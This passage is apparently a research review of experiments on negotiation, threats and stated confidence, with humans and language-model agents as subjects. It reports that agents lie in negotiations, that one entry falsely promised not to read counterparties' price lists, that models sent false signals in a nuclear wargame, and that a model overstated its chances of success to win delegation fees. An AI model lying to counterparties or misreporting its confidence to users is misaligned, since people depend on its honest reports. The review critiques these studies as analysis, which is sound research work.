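An entry named "The Art of the Deal" scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. Its prompt called for ruthless tactics, including personal attacks, false deadlines and invented competition. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents "routinely walked away" from it, so it struggled to claim value. GPT-4 had lost deals in a similar way when given a cunning persona.

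In one negotiation over the chair, the ruthless agent asked for $150. The buyer offered $125, $85 more than the shop would have paid the agent. The agent refused and asked for $140. The buyer then lowered its offer to $120. The agent called this "laughable", and the buyer left to buy from the shop.

The insults may not have mattered here. The buyer could get a similar chair for $120, so it had good reason to leave a seller who would not go below $140. A deliberately hopeless entry called "Loser" lost a sale for the same reason when it politely refused to take less than $200.

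The ruthless agent was also bad at hiding its weakness. It was prompted to exaggerate the competition, but it twice volunteered that the shop would pay only $40. It also insisted that it was "not desperate," which could hardly persuade a buyer who had just learned how poor the agent's outside option was.

According to Católica Lisbon, the entry that claimed the least value allowed its agent to do almost anything, including lie, cheat and manipulate. The agent did badly partly because counterparties left and partly because the deals it made were poor, so its aggression doesn't seem to have won better terms from those who stayed.

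"Therapist 2.0" scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. The instructions in its prompt were to build rapport, sympathise and ask questions, but also to use whatever it learned to get the best possible deal. It had to make an extreme first offer and never reveal its own limits.

This agent also asked $150 for the chair. It then came down to $135, $130, $128 and finally $126 with a small cushion, while praising the buyer and asking about their living room. The buyer accepted. Unless the cushion was worth at least $6, the buyer would have done better at the shop.

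MIT Sloan reports that this agent did well at reaching deals, claiming value, creating value and satisfying its counterparties. But the chair sale suggests that its friendliness was only part of the reason. The friendly agent came down by $24, whereas the ruthless agent came down by $10. A seller who came down by $24 without showing any sympathy might also have sold the chair for $126.

### Many differences in each prompt

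In the round robin, every agent met every other agent in both roles, so no agent earned more just because it had drawn easy opponents. The differences in earnings must come largely from the prompts.

However, the entrants decided what else to put in their prompts, so a friendly prompt might also tell the agent to settle quickly, offer extras or look for a compromise. The scoring instructions listed opening with an anchor and exploiting an outside option as examples of dominance, so the dominance score covers what an agent demands as well as how it talks.

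Agents with more dominant prompts expressed less gratitude but, unexpectedly, used slightly more hedges such as "maybe" and "I think". Warmer agents expressed more gratitude, asked more questions and used more positive language. These could be signs of a different strategy rather than causes of the extra deals. A seller who asks many questions may learn what the buyer wants.

The comparison of completed deals has another weakness. If a ruthless agent drives away counterparties who resist, most of its completed deals will be with those who were willing to concede. Its average terms would then look good even if its insults never persuaded anyone. The same selection could make warm agents look weaker, because they keep some difficult counterparties in the negotiation and have to offer them better terms.

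Vaccaro and colleagues found that agents with warm prompts did better against this field. They did not add friendly or hostile sentences to otherwise identical prompts, so their results do not show that a friendly sentence would have saved the ruthless agent's sale.

Two other entries succeeded by methods that had little to do with manner. Before bargaining, the overall winner, "NegoMate", had to analyse its goals, its own limits and the other side's likely priorities, and it had to keep this analysis hidden. It earned the most points in the contract scenarios and came second for counterparty satisfaction.

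The other, "Inject+Voss", asked each counterparty to list their next two offers and their best and final one, falsely promising not to see the list. One buyer answered with $100, $110 and $120, and the agent accepted the $120. With this trick, the agent ranked second for value claimed but in roughly the bottom eighth for counterparty satisfaction.

### A market for employees' belongings

Anthropic's Project Deal, in which the cowboy agent bought its bicycle, tested how well agents trade real goods. Claude interviewed each of the 69 employees for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain, then used the answers to brief the agents. Each employee had a budget of $100.

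The agents then traded for a week on Slack, the company's messaging system, without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four markets in parallel with the same people and goods, but carried out the deals from only one. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

Some participants wanted their agents to be nice to their colleagues, while others wanted them to open low and bargain hard. Aggressive sellers got higher prices, mainly because they had asked for more. They were also about 5 percentage points more likely to sell an item, and aggressive buyers paid about $0.56 more, but either of these differences could easily be due to chance.

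Manner may still matter. With so few participants, the estimate for sales is compatible with anything from about 8 points fewer to 18 points more, which leaves room for an effect as large as the one associated with warmth in the MIT tournament. The tournament's organisers also told the model to take all its behaviour from the entrant's advice, which probably made the agents' styles more extreme.

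### Ability that nobody announced

Project Deal measured the effect of an agent's actual ability more convincingly. In two of the four markets, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The other two markets used only Opus. Anthropic did not tell the participants about this part of the experiment.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku |
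|---|---|
| Deals per participant | +2.07 |
| Chance of selling an item | +6.6 percentage points (*p* = 0.057) |
| Price received as a seller | +$2.68 |
| Price paid as a buyer | −$2.45 |

These are large differences in a market where the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. The price estimates include only items that sold, so some of the advantage may come from finding better opportunities rather than bargaining better.

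An agent's actual ability affects which offers it makes, which it accepts and which buyers it finds. Its displayed ability is what the counterparty infers from its tone, claims or reputation. Opus got better prices without having to announce that it was the stronger model. Asking an agent to be aggressive could make it look tough without making it any better at choosing offers.

The model had a clear effect and aggressive instructions did not, but we should not read too much into this contrast. Anthropic assigned the models at random and could compare the same person or item across markets. Participants chose their own instructions, so Anthropic could only compare the effect of instructions between different people, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

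Participants showed no clear sign of noticing when they had the weaker model. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. They were slightly more satisfied with deals made by Opus, but the difference could be due to chance.

Anthropic also asked participants to rank the bundles of goods they had bought and sold in the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the result from Opus and 11 the result from Haiku. With only 28 people, this could mean that nobody noticed a difference, or that a modest majority did.

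The people whom the agents represented gave these ratings, while the other side gave the ratings in the MIT tournament. Neither set is a good measure of how well an agent bargained. For example, a participant who sees only a $38 sale cannot know that another agent would have got $65.

### Lies and reputation in business-school cases

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) counted how often agents lied, which the MIT tournament and Project Deal did not. It matched 13 newer models against each other in cases from a business-school negotiation course. The agents had six rounds to agree on the price of an item or the terms of a job or licence. Each agent's score was its share of the surplus, or "pie".

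Lie rates varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Pro lied about 40 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2 about 34 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 32 per cent and Grok 4 only 11 per cent. Agents that lied more than their opponents got a larger share of the surplus. This association was small in practical terms, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as strong. A one-unit gap in lie rates went with 3.23 percentage points more of the surplus. If a unit is the difference between always lying and never lying, the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 would predict less than 1 point.

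Models often lied more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate rose from 23 per cent in cases with several issues to 50 per cent in the price negotiation. The rate for OpenAI's o4-mini, set to reason for longer, rose from 6 to 47 per cent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent with only a price to discuss has to rely on claims the counterparty can't check, such as those about its costs, its urgency or other offers.

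They also gave each agent a reputation score. A one-unit advantage in reputation was associated with getting 22.79 percentage points less of the surplus. But the models' average scores differed by only about 0.1, from the mid-0.5s to 0.65, which would predict a loss of just over 2 percentage points.

A good reputation may not have caused even this loss. Taking most of the surplus may itself lower an agent's reputation score. GPT-5, however, was the strongest bargainer in the price negotiation and also had one of the best reputations.

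Better preparation may help with this. In another version of the experiment, agents had to track what both sides wanted and plan each round before replying. Claude Opus 4.5's reputation score rose from 0.632 to 0.662. When two copies of it negotiated a job offer, the surplus they created rose from 80 to 90 per cent of a standard maximum. NegoMate, which also prepared in the MIT tournament, had high earnings and satisfied counterparties.

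Skilled people can also lose to an agent that makes no special show of strength. MBA students at the end of a negotiation course sold a property to GPT-5 and got 40 per cent of the surplus on average. The students were always the sellers, so their role may account for some of the gap. In a job negotiation with several issues, they got 54 per cent, which was not clearly different from an even split.

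### When everybody becomes tougher

MIT Sloan quotes Vaccaro comparing the success of warm agents with Robert Axelrod's tournaments of around 1980, in which "nice" strategies did well when computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player can cooperate or exploit the other. But Axelrod's programs played the same opponent repeatedly and could respond to its earlier moves. The agents in the MIT tournament had no memory of earlier negotiations, so a counterparty could respond to a ruthless agent only by refusing its offers or walking away, and the next counterparty had no information about that agent's earlier behavior.

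The value of a dominant or warm manner in such a tournament therefore depends on the other entrants. In the chair scenario, 50 more points of dominance went with $3 more for the agent and $2.50 less for its counterparty. If these associations were causal and every entrant added 50 points of dominance, each would gain $3 from its own dominance and lose $2.50 from its opponents'. If every entrant added 50 points of warmth instead, each would gain $3 from its own warmth and $4.50 from its opponents'.

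The 157 entrants who took part in both rounds submitted agents that were, on average, less warm and more dominant in the final, even though warm agents had earned more in the preliminary round. According to MIT Sloan, many had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best. A ruthless agent could be a sensible choice for an entrant who expects all the others to stay friendly, but it works less well when they all reason the same way.

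Warmth also helps less where deals rarely fail. About a third of the negotiations in the MIT final ended without a deal, so a friendly agent had many failures to prevent. In *PieArena*, the newer models' deal rates ranged from 79 to 96 per cent. An agent that already closes 96 per cent of its negotiations can gain at most 4 more deals in a hundred by being nicer, and it could still give away part of its share.

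What each side gets without a deal also matters. In the job scenario, an average deal gave each side about 2,150 points, while failing to agree left it with 500. If failing to agree had instead left each side with about 1,900 points, and the agents had bargained in the same way, the extra deals associated with warmth would only just have made up for the worse terms. A tough manner is therefore less risky for an agent with a good outside option.

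If counterparties could remember an agent or warn others about it, a trick like the one "Inject+Voss" used would probably become less effective. A buyer that had once revealed its best price could refuse to do so again, or avoid that seller. Vaccaro and colleagues leave open whether the benefits of warmth would grow as agents came to trust each other, and whether an agent could build trust in early negotiations and exploit it later.

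## Threats and declared intentions in conflict games

A threat to fight is a claim of strength that nobody can check until the fight is due. In the ultimatum games described earlier, threats that cost nothing to make changed offers. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, tested whether such threats also keep rivals away, using an entry-deterrence game in which a defender tries to discourage a series of challengers. The game can represent a firm protecting its market or a government facing several separatist movements.

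### A threat that only one rival can see

The defender meets eight entrants in turn. Each entrant decides whether to challenge, and a challenged defender either fights or concedes. One defender in three is strong, meaning he earns more by fighting than by conceding. The others are weak and earn 160 points by conceding but only 70 by fighting. Entrants know these odds but not which type they face. They can see how the defender responded to earlier challenges.

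A weak defender may fight early on to look strong. Suppose fighting an entrant costs him 90, and each later entrant he scares off gains him 140. If seven entrants are still to come, he comes out ahead if the fight deters just one of them. If only one is still to come, he needs at least a 64 per cent chance of deterring it. He has no reason to fight the last entrant.

In equilibrium, weak defenders fight at first and become more likely to concede as fewer entrants remain. Early entrants expect weak and strong defenders alike to fight, so they stay out. Entrants who have seen a defender concede know he is weak and challenge him.

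Threats should not affect an entrant's decision. Both types of defender want entrants to stay away, so both will threaten to fight, and an entrant can't tell from a threat which type it faces.

The student participants first played the whole game five times without messages. They then played a version in which the defender had to tell each entrant whether he would fight. Only that entrant saw the message, and the two met just once in each repetition of the game, so a defender could not build a reputation for keeping his word. Defenders threatened to fight 91 per cent of the time.

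| Entrant's situation | Challenged without a threat | Challenged after a threat |
|---|---|---|
| First entrant | 83% | 38% |
| Second entrant, defender not yet challenged | 100% | 52% |
| Second entrant, defender fought the first | 26% | 12% |
| Any later entrant, defender has conceded before | 95% | 85% |

The differences in the top two rows are statistically clear, but those in the bottom two could be due to chance because the same few people made many of the decisions. Among defenders who had never conceded, threats stopped deterring entrants after the second one. Late entrants, who could judge the defender by his past actions, were slightly more likely to challenge after receiving a threat.

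Threats also affected the people who made them. About nine in ten defenders, when weak, fought the first entrant more often in the version with messages than in the silent one. The average increase was 16 percentage points (*p* = 0.06). With later entrants, the difference disappeared among weak defenders who had not yet conceded.

Weak defenders who had already conceded to somebody fought 17 per cent of the time in the version with threats and less than 3 per cent in the silent version. Each of these fights reduced their payoff by 90 points, and in theory they could no longer convince anyone that they were strong. However, this comparison is based on only eight people.

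### Why entrants took notice

Entrants could learn very little about a defender's type from a threat. Even if every strong defender threatened, strong defenders would have made up only about 37 per cent of those who threatened, compared with 33 per cent of all defenders. But weak defenders were 16 percentage points more likely to fight after threatening, and because they were two thirds of all defenders, this raised an entrant's risk of a fight by about 11 points. Entrants therefore had some reason to be more careful, though perhaps not enough to justify such a large fall in challenges.

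Tingley and Walter suggest that skilled players used threats to show that they understood the game and therefore knew that an early fight can benefit a defender. But few defenders declined to threaten, so a threat cannot have revealed much about skill. Tingley and Walter also mention that people may dislike lying or want to act consistently, which would explain why weak defenders carried out threats that nobody else knew about.

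The message may also have reminded entrants that a fight was possible. In the silent version, 83 per cent of first entrants challenged, although in equilibrium none should have. Most had apparently not worked out that a weak defender has a reason to fight early. Threats moved both sides closer to the behavior that theory predicts for a game without talk.

Because everybody played the silent version first, experience could explain part of the difference. Tingley and Walter found that entry hardly changed over the five silent repetitions, so gradual learning is unlikely to have caused a sudden drop of 45 points. Still, reversing the order in half the sessions would have tested this better. The sample was also small, with 16 entrants and 16 defenders.

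Tingley and Walter cite other studies that found weaker effects. In a market-entry experiment by Sundali and Seale, players exaggerated their intention to enter, but this did not influence the other players. Sartori studied military disputes between 1816 and 1993 and found that a state's diplomatic statements could change an adversary's mind only if the state had already made its words credible through a costly use of force. Verbal threats probably work best on an entrant who has never seen the defender act.

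### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied declared intentions in a longer conflict, with the same two players meeting over many turns. Language models led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

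On each turn, a model first assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then declared what it intended to do, which Payne calls its signal, and privately chose an action. It had 30 options, and Payne gave each one a number that the models could not see. The table shows some of them.

| Option | Number |
|---|---|
| Complete surrender | −95 |
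| Return to the starting line | 0 |
| Large military exercises | 40 |
| Full-scale conventional assault | 80 |
| Announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" | 125 |
| Nuclear test as a demonstration | 250 |
| Tactical nuclear strike on a military target | 450 |
| Several tactical nuclear strikes | 725 |
| Threat to destroy major cities | 850 |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1000 |

Both sides moved at the same time. The side with the higher action generally gained territory, and gained more when the difference was larger. A lead of 5 points won the game outright. The one restriction on threats was that a threat against cities counted for no more than a lesser nuclear threat, at 350, until somebody had used a nuclear weapon.

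A model saw its opponent's signal only on the following turn, together with the action the opponent had taken. A false signal therefore came too late to mislead the model about the turn it described, and could only affect what the model expected later. The students in Tingley and Walter's experiment, by contrast, received the threat before they decided whether to challenge.

Each signal also included a conditional statement, such as a warning that the model would retaliate if its opponent used nuclear weapons. These statements could still influence the opponent on later turns.

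### Measuring the gap between signal and action

Payne subtracted the signal's number from the action's number and counted a gap of up to about 50 points as a match. On every turn, the models also rated their opponents on whether recent signals had matched actions (shown below) and on resolve, meaning whether the opponent followed through on its stated aims and conditional threats.

| Model | Action matched signal | Action exceeded signal | Action fell short | Rated highly credible | Rated not credible |
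|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 51% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 52% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 21% | 21% |

Opponents rated the resolve of Claude as highly credible 46 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2's 51 per cent and Gemini's 26 per cent.

The program showed the models their opponent's last five signals and actions side by side, with a note saying whether they matched, and kept serious breaches on record for longer. The models could therefore make these ratings without detecting any lies. The ratings show that the models could use this record to judge an opponent, but not that they could tell a false signal from a true one in advance.

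Claude's honesty seemed to depend on the stakes. For actions below 200, its signals and actions matched 84 per cent of the time. It exceeded its signal in 70 per cent of its actions between 200 and 500, and in 60 per cent of those above 500. Payne interprets this as a strategy of earning trust when the stakes were low and exploiting it once the conflict turned nuclear.

The way he measured the gap exaggerates this pattern because the options are close together at the bottom of the scale and far apart at the top. A model that announces military exercises (40) and then launches a full-scale assault (80) counts as matching its signal, while one that announces a nuclear demonstration (250) and then moves one step up, to a nuclear threat against the opponent's forces (350), counts as exceeding it.

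Payne also grouped the turns by the level of the action, and a high action has more possible signals below it than a low one. Suppose a model chooses its signal and its action independently at random, with 100, 350 and 850 equally likely for each. Its action will exceed its signal in none of the turns where the action is 100, a third of those where it is 350 and two thirds of those where it is 850. The model would appear to become more deceptive as the stakes rose, even though it had no strategy.

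Most of Claude's low-level actions matched its signals, so the signals were clearly not random. But grouping the turns by signal instead would show how far an opponent could rely on a particular announcement. The sample is also fairly small. Claude's overall match rate implies that only about a quarter of its roughly 190 actions were above 200, so the 60 and 70 per cent figures together describe around 45 actions.

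### Eighteen turns of restraint

GPT-5.2's most dramatic attack came in a game against Gemini with a limit of 20 turns. Both leaders were told that defeat would destroy their governments. According to Payne, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns signalling more force than it used. On turn 18, for instance, it signalled a nuclear threat (350) but launched only a conventional assault (80). On turn 19 it chose several tactical nuclear strikes (725). A random accident built into the game then turned these into strategic nuclear war (1000).

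Gemini had predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it signaled. Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint. That reputation did mislead Gemini, but GPT-5.2 signaled honestly on the decisive turn. Its signal and action were both 725, and Gemini could not have seen the signal in time.

In the private explanations that Payne quotes, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was losing territory and had to act before the deadline at turn 20. It did not mention having lulled Gemini into complacency, and Payne leaves open whether it had intended to. It may simply have held back until it ran out of time.

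GPT-5.2 was also more aggressive with a deadline in the other games. Against the other two models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. The average level of its actions rose from 78 to 200. Even so, if deadlines made no difference, a split of wins this uneven in either direction would occur about 6 per cent of the time.

The scenarios with deadlines also contained other reasons to escalate. In one, the leaders were told that survival required decisive nuclear action, and in another that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's.

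### Were the false signals spontaneous?

Payne reports that the models attempted deception spontaneously. They were not told to lie, but the format strongly hinted that they could. They had to provide a signal and an action separately, and every turn began with questions about whether the opponent's signals matched its actions.

A mismatch between the model's signal and its action is not necessarily an attempt to deceive. The model produced the signal first, so its plan could have changed before it acted. Calling the signal a misrepresentation requires evidence that it was intended to make the opponent believe something false.

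Payne's main evidence about Claude does not show this. On turn 40 of a game against GPT-5.2, Claude signalled that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175), then threatened to destroy cities (850). Payne quotes Claude's explanation as explicitly acknowledging its strategy. But Claude was explaining why its action went beyond the move it had predicted from GPT-5.2, as the format required. Turn 40 was also the last turn of the game, so GPT-5.2 had no chance to act on the signal.

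There is better evidence for Gemini. It described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool and wrote that it could keep its public fervor separate from its private calculations. This was partly due to its role, since the profile of Premier Beta, one of the two leaders, called him cunning and said that his unpredictable behavior kept adversaries guessing. Claude made a similar remark about unpredictability when it played Beta.

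The role cannot explain everything, however, because Payne had all three models play both leaders, and GPT-5.2 never described unpredictability as a strategy. The models evidently differed in how they used the opportunity to send a false signal. To find out whether they would deceive without being offered that opportunity, an experimenter could let them write to each other freely, drop the questions about honesty, and count the false statements of intention.

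### Whether the threats worked

Payne counted 285 conditional threats. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27 per cent) and escalated or stayed at the same level after the rest.

He says in his abstract that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The count shows only that compliance was uncommon, because it combines opponents who escalated with those who stayed where they were.

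There is also no comparison with turns on which nobody made a threat. In Tingley and Walter's experiment, 62 per cent of first entrants stayed out after a threat and only 17 per cent without one, which shows that the threat mattered. The nuclear game had no silent version. It probably also had few turns without a threat, since GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and played only about 280 turns in all, counting both copies when it played itself.

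A reputation for carrying out threats made little difference to whether the threats worked. Opponents de-escalated after 29 per cent of Claude's threats and 27 per cent of GPT-5.2's, although Payne says GPT-5.2 consistently failed to act on its threats. But Claude made only 34 threats, so its true success rate could plausibly be between 17 and 46 per cent.

Nuclear actions were no more successful than words. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 actions at or above the level of nuclear signalling. For nuclear strikes and more severe actions, Payne gives the rate as 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent (4 of 28 cases) in another.

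Payne's models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions or withdrawing. The mildest action they took, returning to the starting line, accounted for 6.9 per cent of their choices. The scoring rules may explain why they so rarely gave way. A model that responded to a threat with a milder action would lose territory if its opponent kept up the pressure, whereas in Tingley and Walter's game, an entrant who stays out avoids the fight and gives up only the chance of a larger gain.

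### Did mutual credibility speed up the conflict?

Payne also argues that escalation was faster when both sides found each other credible. His evidence comes from the three games in which a model played itself.

| Pair | Credibility on both sides | First nuclear move | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

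The two copies of Claude did escalate quickly. But the Gemini pair, which had low credibility, made a nuclear move first, and the GPT-5.2 pair, which had high credibility, played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The three games do not follow the pattern that Payne describes, and with only one such game per model, the comparison could not isolate the effect of credibility even if they did.

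His related point about GPT-5.2 is more plausible. In games without a deadline, its opponents came to trust that it would hold back, and they escalated against it. A player can be very credible and still fail to deter anyone if others believe it won't fight. GPT-5.2's four losses are consistent with this, though under the scoring rules it would also have lost territory by holding back, whatever its opponents believed.

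### Accidents and the number of games

Whenever a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. The program told the affected model that this was an accident but did not tell its opponent. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games.

An online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that these accidents could only make the models look more aggressive, and that Payne included them in his figures for the models' behavior. Models reached strategic nuclear war three times. GPT-5.2 did so twice, both times by accident, and Gemini did so once, deliberately. Payne reports this, but he also describes GPT-5.2 as willing to escalate that far.

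Accidents can also make an honest signal look false. In his account of turn 19, Payne lists GPT-5.2's signal as 725 and its action as 1000. If he treated every accident this way, accidents could account for up to 46 of the roughly 105 actions that exceeded their signals. Accidents happened only at nuclear levels, where Claude appeared most deceptive. Opponents would also have seen these actions as breaches and may have rated the model less credible as a result. A model could have said the escalation was unintended, but none did.

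The 21 games were spread over seven scenarios, so any two models met about once in each scenario. A single accident or unusual choice could therefore decide how a model appeared to behave in that scenario. Payne accepts that there were too few games for firm statistical conclusions about all of his findings.

An earlier tournament by Payne and Alloui-Cros, in which older models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, gives some support for the differences between models. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Gemini played ruthlessly, OpenAI's models were highly cooperative and Claude was flexible. The version of Claude Sonnet 4 in the nuclear game dates from May 2025, and the makers of all three models have since released newer ones, which may behave differently.

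### Where the escalation came from

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models show how those models behave, not how human leaders would. They think the models escalated because of their training data. Books on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve much more than backing down or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts seldom appear in that data.

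League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that the goals of the game may matter more. In their own wargame, two AI-controlled states with a border dispute avoided war, and did so again when one state received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that state to settle the dispute on its own terms.

This fits Payne's results, since his scenarios described defeat as disastrous and his rules rewarded escalation. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu of mostly military and nuclear options. League and Dawson say they don't know which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model, varying the goals and the menu separately.

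Payne does not appear to have published a reply to either article. Both explanations could be partly right, because a model familiar with the literature on nuclear threats might draw on it only when the game gives it a reason to win.

### Comparing the students with the models

Tingley and Walter's results are good evidence that a costless threat can deter people who know nothing else about the speaker. Payne's results do not show that language models are harder to deter. His models received each threat after the turn on which it was made, usually had a record of what the opponent had done, and lost ground if they backed down. All three conditions would probably weaken a threat against people too. After seeing a few turns of play, Tingley and Walter's students largely stopped responding to threats from defenders who had never conceded.

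Making a threat also seemed to commit the students to carrying it out. We cannot tell whether it had the same effect on the models, because they had to send a signal on every turn. GPT-5.2 fell short of its signals more often than it exceeded them, but it might have used even less force if it had not declared anything.

In the entry-deterrence game, a researcher could have language models play the first entrant, randomly show half of them a threat and the other half no message, and compare how often they challenge. Showing some entrants a record of the defender's past fights or concessions would test whether the models also give less weight to threats when they have better evidence. The researcher could then have the same models play weak defenders, with and without the chance to threaten, to see whether they fight more often after saying they will.

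## Stated confidence and the decision to delegate

A false claim of ability goes undetected until somebody relies on it, just as an empty threat goes undetected until somebody challenges it. AI agents make claims of ability whenever they tell a user how confident they are about a task. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model an agent that earns a fee each time the user hands over a task, which gives it a reason to sound more confident than it is. They then put a language model in the agent's place and told the model its true chance of success, so a false report could not be an honest mistake.

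### A fee, a threshold and a reputation

The game has two rounds. In each, the user has a task that is worth 1 if it succeeds. She can do it herself, which always works but takes 0.50 worth of effort, or delegate it for a fee of 0.10, which the agent keeps even if the task fails. Doing it herself leaves her with 0.50, and delegating leaves her with *p* − 0.10 on average, where *p* is the agent's chance of success. She should therefore delegate when *p* is above 0.60.

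The agent privately learns whether the task is easy, with an 85 per cent chance of success, or hard, with a 15 per cent chance. It then reports one of these two figures. An able agent finds 80 per cent of tasks easy, and a less able one only 20 per cent. An honest agent always reports the truth. A strategic agent reports whichever figure should earn it the most in fees, with a weight of δ on the first round and 1 − δ on the second, so a high δ means it cares mainly about the present.

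The user starts with separate estimates of the chances that the agent is honest and that it is able. She revises both after the report, and again after seeing the result if she delegated. If she did the task herself, she never learns how the agent would have done. An honest agent also fails at 15 per cent of easy tasks, so a failure does not expose a lie the way disclosing the sum did in the ultimatum games.

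### When overstating pays

Suppose the user thinks the agent is equally likely to be honest or strategic, and equally likely to be able or not. She also expects every strategic agent to report high confidence. Out of 100 tasks, agents report high confidence on all 50 easy ones and on the 25 hard ones given to strategic agents. A high report therefore means a 62 per cent chance of success, just enough for her to delegate.

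If the agent then succeeds, she would take a high second-round report to mean a 68 per cent chance of success, and she delegates again. If it fails, the figure drops to 45 per cent and she does the next task herself. Only an honest agent would have reported low confidence, so after a low report she trusts whatever the agent reports next.

A strategic agent with a hard task can bluff, which earns a fee now and leaves a 15 per cent chance of a second. It can instead admit the task is hard, which gives up the first fee but secures the second.

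| Weight on the first round (δ) | Expected payoff from reporting high | Expected payoff from reporting low |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.070 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 | 0.036 | 0.075 |

An impatient agent should bluff, while a patient one should not as long as the user expects bluffing. But patient agents cannot all stay honest, because if no strategic agent bluffed, a high report would always mean an easy task. The user would then blame any failure on bad luck, and bluffing would carry no penalty.

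With δ at 0.25, Arghal and colleagues' formulas give an equilibrium in which strategic agents bluff on about 65 per cent of hard tasks. At this rate, a low report raises the user's estimate that the agent is honest from 50 to 74 per cent, but lowers the share of tasks she expects it to find easy from 50 to 32 per cent. She then has no preference between delegating the next task and doing it herself. If she delegates 48 per cent of the time, a low report and a bluff are each worth 0.036 to the agent.

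Arghal and colleagues prove that it is not an equilibrium for strategic agents to always report honestly in either round. In the second round, this is because the agent has no future fees to protect. The proof for the first round assumes that the players will not settle on a second-round outcome that is worse for both.

A good reputation can encourage bluffing. If the user is 90 per cent sure that the agent is honest and 90 per cent sure that it is able, she will still trust it after a failure, so a strategic agent should bluff on every hard task, no matter how patient it is. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that reputation gives agents strong incentives to be truthful, because a damaged one limits what they can earn later. In this game, that incentive works only when a failure would damage the agent's reputation enough to lose the user's trust.

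### When understating pays

An agent gains by hiding that a task is easy only if the user thinks success is more likely after a report of low confidence than after one of high confidence. This can happen if she thinks most agents are strategic. Suppose she thinks 30 per cent of agents are honest and 70 per cent are able, and δ is 0.25. Strategic agents report low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on 58 per cent of hard ones. The chance of success is then 61 per cent after a low report and 53 per cent after a high one, so she delegates only after low reports.

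A strategic agent with an easy task expects 0.096 from a low report, because it gets the fee now and will probably get another. A high report would earn it only the second fee, worth 0.075. Honest agents report all their easy tasks as easy, so strategic agents can reverse the meaning of the reports only if they outnumber the honest ones. The same beliefs allow an ordinary equilibrium in which high reports win the work, so understating is profitable only if both sides already expect it.

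### What the language model reported

The experiment used one model, gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025. Arghal and colleagues combined five levels of trust in the agent's honesty with five levels of trust in its ability and four values of δ to make 100 situations. In each situation, the model faced an easy task 20 times and a hard task 20 times, and it gave 3,999 valid reports in total. The user was a mathematical rule described in the prompt, and the second round never took place.

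The prompt gave the payoffs, the user's beliefs and the true chance of success. The model was told that it was "STRATEGIC and HIGH-ABILITY" and that a strategic agent's signal need not match the truth. For each possible report, it had to estimate its payoff in this round and the next. It then chose the report with the highest weighted total of the two payoffs.

The agent reported high confidence on 98 per cent of easy tasks and 56 per cent of hard ones. The table shows the rates for hard tasks, with the equilibrium rates in brackets. The rows divide users into three groups: those who would still trust the agent after a failed bluff, those who would not, and those who trust it too little at the start for the theory to make a prediction.

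| User's trust in the agent | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives a failure | 55% (100%) | 64% (100%) | 58% (100%) | 75% (100%) |
| Lost after a failure | 57% (57%) | 59% (57%) | 53% (57%) | 69% (100%) |
| Too low at the start | 38% | 50% | 46% | 53% |

Arghal and colleagues report a mean bluffing rate of 0.716 where, in theory, the agent should always bluff. This figure covers only the 16 situations in the top two rows with δ at 0.65. In theory, the agent should also always bluff in the other 21 situations in the top row, where the model averaged 0.59. Including them lowers the mean to about 0.65.

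The model bluffed more when δ was 0.65, both with users who would stop trusting it after a failure and with users who would forgive one. The increase was appropriate only with the first group, because patience (δ) should not have affected how much it bluffed with forgiving users.

These results show that the model will misreport its chances when it has an incentive to do so and a role that permits it, but not that it would do so unprompted. Researchers could measure how much of the bluffing came from the word "strategic" rather than the fee by paying the agent the same whether or not the user delegated.

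### Too pessimistic about the user

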